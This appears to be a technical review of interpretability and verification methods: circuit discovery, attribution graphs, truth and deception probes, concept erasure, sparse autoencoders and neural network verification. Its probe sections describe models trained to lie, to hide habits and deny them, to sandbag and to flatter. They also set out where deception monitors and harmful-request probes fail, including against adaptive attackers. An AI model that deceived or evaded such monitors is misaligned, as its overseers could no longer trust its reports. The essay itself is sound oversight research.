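In larger models, researchers can't list every candidate circuit, but they can check whether their method keeps finding the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2. They started with the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean.

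Measuring exact effects takes two runs of the model for every connection on every prompt, so 30,000 connections and 1,000 prompts would require 60 million runs. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient of the score. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues then created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from it at random with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each version. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their connections. The overlap rose to about 0.8 when they used newly generated datasets or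 paraphrased prompts instead.

The circuits also depended on the researchers' settings. For one Llama model on the greater-than task, changing the settings produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.09. Some of this instability may arise because the circuits are poor, rather than because there are several good ones. On the indirect-object task, each of the seven circuits for that model gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

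Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof of non-identifiability, since larger datasets and better estimates might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This standard would make circuits more trustworthy as descriptions of average behaviour, but it would not recover a head that matters on only one prompt in a hundred, because the estimate is of an average and a larger dataset only makes that estimate more precise.

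### Explaining one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid averaging over prompts by explaining only one. *Circuit Tracing* describes how to build them. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are easier to interpret. In an 18-layer test model, swapping in the replacement preserved the most likely next token for about half of a set of prompts. (The set included only prompts that the original model completed correctly but without great confidence.)

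To study one prompt, they add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong on it, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they have there. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the virtual weight between them, given the frozen attention. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

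*Circuit Tracing* compares an attribution graph, which describes a model's computation on one prompt, to an approximation of a function near a point. For example, the line 6x − 9 touches the curve x² at x = 3, where both equal 9. At x = 4 the line gives 15 instead of 16, and at x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. Similarly, an attribution graph may become inaccurate on other prompts. Even on its own prompt, the graph does not explain why the attention heads attended where they did, and the replacement model used to build it may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

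Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph suggested that it reached this answer both by first identifying the state as Texas and through a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested this in the original model by suppressing its Texas features and activating California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

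That is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that the mechanisms also operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

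Researchers can also use local explanations to form hypotheses. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, and it did. Nainani and colleagues could study how the heads behave on new prompts because earlier work had identified them on other prompts. Hu and colleagues recommend repeating this process to find which parts of an explanation stay the same as conditions change. They cite evidence that the algorithm can remain fairly stable across training and model sizes even when different components carry it out.

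This defence works for claims that a mechanism is present, but it gives much less support to claims that one is absent, even for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

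## Probes and learned feature dictionaries

Researchers use probes to test whether a small classifier can recover some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's activations. This is a narrower question than that of circuit analysis, which is meant to explain how the model reaches its output.

### Training a linear probe

To build a linear probe, researchers collect examples, label each one 1 or 0, run the model on them and record its activations x at one layer. They then look for a weight vector w and a constant b that make

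p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wᵀx + b)))

close to 1 on the examples labelled 1 and close to 0 on the others. Training minimises the average of −ln p(x) over the former and −ln(1 − p(x)) over the latter. For longer texts, a common choice is to average wᵀx over the tokens. The probe flags an input if p exceeds a threshold, and whoever runs it can move the threshold to trade missed cases against false alarms.

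Suppose a probe for truth correctly classifies 97 percent of 1,000 new examples. If those examples are a random sample from some distribution, the probe's accuracy over that distribution is probably within about 1 percentage point of 97 percent. This is a claim about how often the probe matches the labels on that distribution. The formula for the probe's score holds for every input, but the test supports interpreting a high score as "the statement is true" only for inputs like the labelled ones.

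A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction w, either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false statements across many subjects, but pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse.

### When two properties coincide

Take a model whose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement is the answer the model's instructions call for, and −3 if it isn't. In the training data the instructions always call for the truth, so only the first two rows of this table occur:

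| Instructions | Statement | Activation | Score x₁ + 3x₂ | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | True | (1, 3) | 10 | True |
| Tell the truth | False | (−1, −3) | −10 | False |
| Lie | True | (1, −3) | −8 | False |
| Lie | False | (−1, 3) | 8 | True |

Either coordinate alone would separate the training examples. Training that starts from zero weights can only add multiples of (1, 3), so w ends up in that direction and the probe depends mostly on the second coordinate. The probe is right on every example like those in training and wrong on every example where the model is told to lie. If researchers add the last two rows to the training data, labelled by truth, the direction (1, 0) fits all four rows and (1, 3) no longer does.

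Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this failure in real language models. In a simple game, a model had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true answer and the required answer are always the same, and scored it by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie for reward. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

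The second probe's result shows that the model still represented the truth despite the 0.006. However, that probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read only a copy of the bit, which the prompt stated. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100 percent accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so testing only on allies would not have shown which probe stayed accurate with rivals.

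Ordinary negation can cause the same reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the probes for layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. Probes for the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

Whether two probes agree therefore depends on the data. Ying and colleagues measure the agreement between directions w and v as

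wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the two-coordinate example, the agreement between (1, 3) and (1, 0) is 1 on the training data and −1 on the data with instructions to lie. The ordinary cosine between them is 0.32 in both cases. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, their measure explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. But anyone who wants to compute it needs data from the new setting.

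### An illusion in BERT

Researchers also assign meanings to neurons and directions without labels, by reading the inputs that activate them most. The AI Frontiers essay's example of a neuron whose apparent meaning changed comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

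To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences from four collections of text, without knowing how the researchers had picked each group. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 percent of the groups picked at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators found patterns at a similar rate for random directions, in 82 percent of groups, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a direction is special.

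Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences in a dataset that are furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to share a topic, but that topic is likely to differ between datasets.

They distinguish directions that have a meaning only within one dataset from global directions, which keep their meaning in every dataset. They checked pairs of neurons and common words for a steady trend, in which the word became more frequent or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Within any single dataset, between 23 and 30 percent of the pairs had such a trend, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four datasets. Global directions therefore seem to exist, but they can't be recognised from a single dataset.

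### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained the best-known deception probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or to deceive. They gave the model the same factual statements under both instructions and cut each statement off before it became clear whether it was true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which builds on the method, explains that this forces the probe to rely on how the instruction affected the model rather than on the content of the statement.

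Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from its training data, and that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the 96 percent figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deceptive responses in a role-playing dataset.

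The drops were larger in other tests from 2026. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Ying and colleagues tested probes for plain truth and falsehood on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes trained on instructed lies: the one from 2025 and a new one that reads the activations when a model answers "did you lie?"

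| Probe | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-played deception | Insider trading, two datasets | 0.87 and 0.71 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-played deception | Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 |
| 2025 probe | Instructed lies | Other instructed lies | 0.91 |
| 2025 probe | Instructed lies | Lies instilled by training | 0.75 |
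| "Did you lie?" probe | Instructed lies | Other instructed lies | 0.87 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Instructed lies | Lies instilled by training | 0.75 |

The activations often contained the information that the probes missed. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes on each of the three new datasets, the AUROC rose to between 0.87 and 0.95. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on each of them. A probe's failure to detect deception is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

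For the lies instilled by training, Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that have hidden habits and deny them. One kind assumes that the user is a woman, tailors its answers to that, and claims not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the 2025 probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the new one.

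The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 and AUROC of 0.75 suggest that its scores still carried some information but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary chat answers, and it didn't transfer. They conclude that current detectors can contribute to an audit but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95 percent probability".

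Instructed lies may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 on deceptive responses that followed an instruction to deceive and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones.

### What deception probes respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for properties that the probes might have learned in place of truth. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers then compared a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that has learned to detect compliance with instructions will prefer the second. Two other tests separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and from the beliefs of a character it was playing.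 Each of the eight published probes they examined failed at least one of the three. A simple linear probe trained on facts together with answers that go against instructions passed all three, so the training data were at least part of the problem.

Some disagreements about error rates come from different definitions of lying, so flagging the same answer can count as a success in one study and an error in another. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther denies that the Earth is round, because the user receives the same false claim whatever the reason for it. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, treats such answers as honest, along with sarcasm and recited lines. It reports that the 2025 probes often flagged them.

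### More varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger, non-linear probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. In nearly all the transcripts, a reader can tell from the text whether the model's statement is false. For example, the statement may contradict the result of a tool the model has just used.

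They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could recognise from the text, because two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. A probe flagged 94 percent of the lying denials and 3 percent of the honest ones. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this kind of setting a few months earlier, so some of the earlier failures came from the probes and their training data rather than from a limit on what can be read from activations.

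These error rates are good enough for many purposes, but if one answer in 1,000 were a lie, there would be about 32 false alarms for every lie caught. The training data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5 percent of the transcripts include the model's reasoning. When the researchers monitored agents on long computing tasks, general questions about misbehaviour produced false alarms, so they asked about a "hidden side task" instead. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't choose the question as well.

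Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that giving probes access to more of a model's internals, such as additional layers, did not always help them detect unfamiliar types of lies, although larger probes continued to do better.

### Erasing a property from the activations

One result about linear probes does include a universal claim. Belrose and colleagues introduced a method in *LEACE* (2023) that edits activations so that linear predictors can't recover a chosen property Z. The edit is

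r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with Z, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Then for every linear predictor η and every convex loss L (a kind of error measure that includes the one used to train probes),

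E[L(η(r(X)), Z)] ≥ min_b E[L(b, Z)].

After the edit, no linear predictor of Z has a lower average loss than the best constant guess b. The edit gives every class of Z the same average activation, so a linear predictor's average output is also the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the predictor's outputs with this average can't increase a convex loss, so a constant does at least as well.

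The guarantee covers every predictor and loss, but not every input, because E is an average over a distribution. In practice, researchers estimate the edit from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee then holds on that sample but may not hold on new data.

It may also fail for part of the sample. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where Z is whether the patient has a chest tube and the legitimate task is to diagnose a collapsed lung. Suppose that after the edit, each X-ray leaves a single number:

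| Patients | Number of patients | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 40 | −2 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 10 | −5 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 10 | 3 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 40 | 0 |

The average is −1 both for patients with a tube and for those without, so the guarantee holds over all 100 patients. But among those with a collapsed lung, anyone with a value above −3.5 has a tube. A clinic that saw only patients with a collapsed lung could use a linear probe to identify perfectly which of them have a tube.

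The example also shows that the guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. A probe trained on all 100 patients would learn to ignore the value, yet the rule "values below −1 mean a tube" is right for 80 of them, as many as guessing from the diagnosis would get right. Non-linear probes may recover more information.

In real X-rays, He and colleagues could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis after using LEACE. They also proved that if tubes and diagnosis are associated, an edit can't block linear predictors of tubes both overall and within each diagnosis without also removing the linear information about the diagnosis.

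### Learned feature dictionaries

A probe requires someone to choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, instead learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations without labels. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + c) and x̂ = Df + d.

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise the average of

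|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a body of text. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation, and the second keeps most features at zero. The dictionary therefore depends on how often things occur in that text. Suppose there is room for only one more feature. One candidate occurs on one token in 100 and would reduce the squared error by 1 each time. Another occurs on one token in a million and would reduce it by 100. The common feature reduces the average by 0.01 and the rare one by 0.0001, so training favours the common one.

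*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 report by Kissane and colleagues, shows how much a feature dictionary can depend on the text used to train it. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues compared two dictionaries for the same small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The dictionary trained on web text could not express the model's refusal direction with a few interpretable features, and its closest feature was coarse and worked less well for steering the model than the direction itself. A dictionary trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and contained better features for steering.

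More recent work has also found that SAE features are inconsistent on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable. Performance on unfamiliar datasets varied sharply from feature to feature, and ordinary probes outperformed the features on familiar data. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites evidence that training from different random starting points can produce substantially different features for the same layer.

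A feature missing from a dictionary may still be in the model. Training may have split it among many entries or left it in the reconstruction error. A small average error doesn't rule this out. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in a million and accounts for 1 percent of the activation's squared length when it does. Leaving it out adds about one part in 100 million to the relative error, so a dictionary could capture 99.9999 percent of the activations' squared length and still lack it. Leaving out a feature that detects a backdoor's trigger adds nothing to the error if the trigger never appears in the text. The inventory of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped to use as a universal quantifier would need some other guarantee of completeness.

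### Cheap detectors

These problems matter less when a probe is used only as a detector and nobody relies on what its direction means. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so the probe adds very little computation. The best probes did about as well as language models that read each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the least certain 8 percent of requests to a language model reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

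Developers can also measure a probe's errors separately on each kind of input. Kramár and colleagues did this for several kinds, including ordinary traffic, harmless security questions, long documents, multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks. If a probe catches all 300 attacks in a random sample, we can be 95 percent confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses at most 1 percent of attacks from the same distribution.

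Measuring errors this way exposed a weakness with long inputs. Suppose a probe averages its scores over tokens, and a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token while everything else scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens the average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of zero. In a text of 10,000 tokens it is −0.99, and the probe misses the passage. Kramár and colleagues did better with probes that use the highest scores instead of the average, without needing to train on long texts.

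Their techniques worked less well against attackers who adapt to the probe, and did not greatly reduce how often those attacks succeeded. An error rate measured on old attacks doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for inputs the probe misses.

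## Formal verification over an input region

An attacker who adapts to a probe searches for inputs on which the probe fails. A formal verifier can prove that a stated region contains no such inputs, because its analysis covers every point in the region, not just a sample. The verifier needs only the network's weights and an exact description of the failure, not an explanation of how the network works.

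### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a condition on its inputs and a forbidden condition on its outputs. The question is whether

∃x: input condition(x) and forbidden condition(f(x)).

The verifier must find such an x or prove that there is none. A proof establishes the claim for every input that meets the input condition. Many verifiers can also run out of time and return no answer.

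For a classifier of handwritten digits, the input condition might be that no pixel differs by more than ε from a given picture of a 3. The forbidden condition would be that some other digit scores at least as high as 3. This regional claim covers only inputs close to one picture, but a region can also be large. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

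### Bounding and splitting

Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1,

and suppose that any output above 1.5 is forbidden. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity separately. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The range [−1, 2] contains every possible output, but it is too wide to rule out 1.5. To reach 2, the first ReLU would have to receive x = 1 while the second received an x of 0 or less.

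We can solve this by splitting the region at 0 and treating f as a linear function on each piece. For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. For x ≥ 0, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The exact range is therefore [0, 1], so the forbidden output is impossible. Splitting alone would not be enough, because interval arithmetic does not cancel the two x's and still gives [0, 2] on the right half.

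Bound propagation carries guaranteed ranges like these through a network layer by layer. Better versions use lines instead of fixed intervals. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The first ReLU is simply x + 1 here, so

(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The upper bound rises to 2 with α = 0, but it is 1 everywhere with α = 1, which gives the exact range without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to tighten its bounds. It won the competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

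In a larger network, the lines bounding each ReLU leave some slack, and the slack accumulates. If the bounds don't settle the question, the verifier uses branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. The verifier picks a ReLU that the bounds allow to be either active or inactive and creates two subproblems. In one the ReLU is active and passes its input on, and in the other it is inactive and outputs 0. The verifier then bounds each subproblem, discards those in which the forbidden output is impossible, and splits the rest again.

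A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region, like the first one in the example, never needs a split. Smaller regions leave fewer ReLUs undecided, so proving a claim over a smaller region usually takes less computation.

### Why exact verification is hard

Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is linear, and standard methods can decide the question quickly. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations if all of them were undecided.

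Katz and colleagues therefore delay the splits. Their algorithm, Reluplex, starts with a tentative solution that may violate some ReLU constraints, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU only if repeated repairs fail. This let them verify networks ten times as large as earlier methods could handle. Still, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can grow exponentially.

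No known method avoids this, because finding a violating input is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, which here means running the network on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and nobody has found a method that solves every instance of one quickly.

To prove this, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) satisfies all of them. For this clause, the network computes

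y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If a = b = 0 and c = 1, the clause is false and y = 0. Every other assignment gives y = 1. The network adds up the y's of all n clauses, and the forbidden output is a total of n. An input that produces this total satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

The inputs so far are only 0s and 1s. The paper's extra condition for inputs between 0 and 1 also accepts 0.5. An easy way to repair the proof is to require that ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equal ½, which is true only for x = 0 and x = 1.

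In a network built this way, finding such an input can be as hard as solving a hard logic puzzle, and if none exists, there may be no short proof of that. These are worst-case results, and trained networks can be easier to verify, as the ACAS Xu proofs show.

### The hardness of finding explanations

Verification checks a claim that has already been stated. Finding a small explanation that makes the claim true is a separate problem and can be harder. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for circuits in multilayer perceptrons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network after the rest of the network is removed. The whole network is always sufficient, so the hard part is finding a small circuit.

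In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied explanations in terms of input features instead of neurons. A set of features is sufficient if holding their values fixed keeps the network's decision the same, whatever values the other features take.

| Question about a multilayer perceptron | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
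| Is there a sufficient set of at most k input features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this particular set of input features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

In a coNP problem, a single counterexample is enough to check a "no" answer quickly. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?" Checking a proposed circuit can itself require solving a verification problem. Complexity theorists widely believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP or coNP.

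Covering every input makes the search harder for circuits but easier for input features. In the example of the 20-bit trigger neuron, fixing any one of the eight positions where the trigger has a 1 guarantees an output of 0 on the all-zeros string, so there are eight different smallest explanations. Other networks can have exponentially many candidates to compare. Over all strings, the trigger neuron's only sufficient set is all 20 bits, because flipping any bit of the trigger changes the output. Bassan and colleagues prove that the smallest set for all inputs is always unique, and that a verifier can find it by testing one feature at a time. However, that set may be uninformative because it can include every feature, as it does for the trigger neuron.

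Adolfi and colleagues found that the circuit problem stays hard for shallow networks, and that several kinds of approximation don't make it easier. But an efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. The rest of the circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which delete one component at a time, often find circuits of this kind.

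They also argue that the gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why some circuits match a network on a dataset and fail elsewhere. That is plausible for automated searches. But a circuit tested only on a dataset could fail elsewhere even if a better one were easy to find, because the test didn't rule that out.

### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to search for circuits that meet their two definitions of robustness. In symbols, let C be a circuit in a network G, and let f_C(z; a) be its output on input z when everything outside C is fixed at the values a. For given inputs x₁, …, xₖ, a radius ε and a tolerance δ, the circuit is input-robust if

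|f_C(z; a) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of some xⱼ.

Now let h(z) be the activations that the components outside C have when the full network processes z. The circuit is patching-robust if

|f_C(xⱼ; h(z)) − f_G(xⱼ)| ≤ δ for every xⱼ and every z in a stated region.

A circuit can be patching-robust without being input-robust. For example, let C be the first ReLU in the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), and let z be any input within ε = 0.2 of 0.8. The error tolerance is δ = 0.5. If the second ReLU is fixed at 0, the circuit outputs z + 1 on input z, while the network outputs 1. The error is z, which is at least 0.6 and therefore exceeds δ, so the circuit is not input-robust. If the second ReLU is instead fixed at its value on z, the circuit outputs 1.8 − z on input 0.8. This is within 0.2 of the network's output of 1, so the circuit is patching-robust.

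Verifiers usually check a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one. To test input robustness, they feed both parts the same input and require their outputs to differ by at most δ. To test patching robustness, they feed xⱼ to the circuit copy and a varying input z to the full network, which supplies the activations that the circuit copy lacks. The verifier compares the circuit's output with the network's precomputed output on xⱼ.

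The search starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layers. It deletes a component if the circuit still passes the test without it. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests only the sampled images with one in which α,β-CROWN must certify input robustness before each deletion. They ran each version on 100 batches of images per dataset. The circuit sizes below are averages, counted in neurons for MNIST and in convolutional filters for the other datasets.

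| Dataset | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Sampling: seconds | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 100% | 612 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 100% | 991 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 100% | 180 |

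The 100 percent figure follows from the method, which never accepts an uncertified deletion. More interestingly, the guarantee required only a few extra components. But certification took about 2,000 times as long as sampling, even though the MNIST network has just 34 neurons and 10,479 parameters.

The low figures for sampling depend partly on the test used. For MNIST, the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the network's. When the test instead required the circuit to preserve half of the network's original lead over the runner-up digit, 73 percent of the sampled circuits passed. When it limited the error in all ten scores to 4, only 6 percent passed.

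Results for patching were similar. When the researchers found circuits by setting the missing components to zero, the circuits were patching-robust in 38 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. When they used averages instead of zeros, the range was 33 to 63 percent. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31 percent of all cases on CIFAR-10.

The certified circuits also grew with the region. On MNIST, they averaged 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 28.8 at a radius of 0.05. At the larger radius, none of the sampled circuits were robust, but the certified circuit contained 85 percent of the network, so it simplified the network very little. On TaxiNet, the certified circuits already needed an average of 7.9 of the network's 8 filters at a radius of 0.01.

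A search that deletes one component at a time can also keep two components that cancel each other, even though it could safely delete both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and the patching region meets one further condition. Any mixture of activations from different inputs in that region must also be one that some single input there could produce. The last condition is hard to meet because a network's components all respond to the same input, so their activations are usually related.

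Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components might exist. Finding a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit took thousands of verifier calls per batch for the 34-neuron network.

### The present limits of scale

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 verifiers in a competition in July 2026. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In some of its 18 problems only one pixel could vary, while in others all 150,528 input values could. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty because a large network may have few undecided ReLUs when only one pixel varies.

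Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together and softmax isn't piecewise linear. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers and a simplified form of normalisation. They classified about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, and the verifiers had 100 seconds per problem. The benchmark's designers had removed problems that simple bounds could solve and problems where an attack found a counterexample. Even the one-layer language model in which Anthropic's researchers catalogued interference weights is about 40 times as large as these networks.

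Verifiers are improving, and AI now helps write them. The runner-up in the competition, vibecheck, was built in two months of work with Claude Code. Better engineering can let verifiers handle more networks in practice, but it doesn't remove the exponential worst case.

A verifier's positive answer isn't always a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as verified if none of the outputs it finds violate it. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition discourages errors by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a correct one.

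Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they run a network. A proof about the exact function may therefore not hold for the running program if the output comes very close to the forbidden range. Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples by running the network with fixed software, and put those that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

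### Small regions and whole domains

Certifying a network around many images leaves nearly all inputs unchecked. For a 784-pixel MNIST image with brightness from 0 to 1, if each pixel may change by up to 0.01, the region around the image fills at most about 10⁻¹³³² of the input space. A million such regions fill at most about 10⁻¹³²⁶. The remaining space is mostly noise that nobody is likely to submit, but it also contains every handwritten 3 that differs from each certified image by more than 0.01 in at least one pixel, as well as any image with a black trigger pattern added to a white corner.

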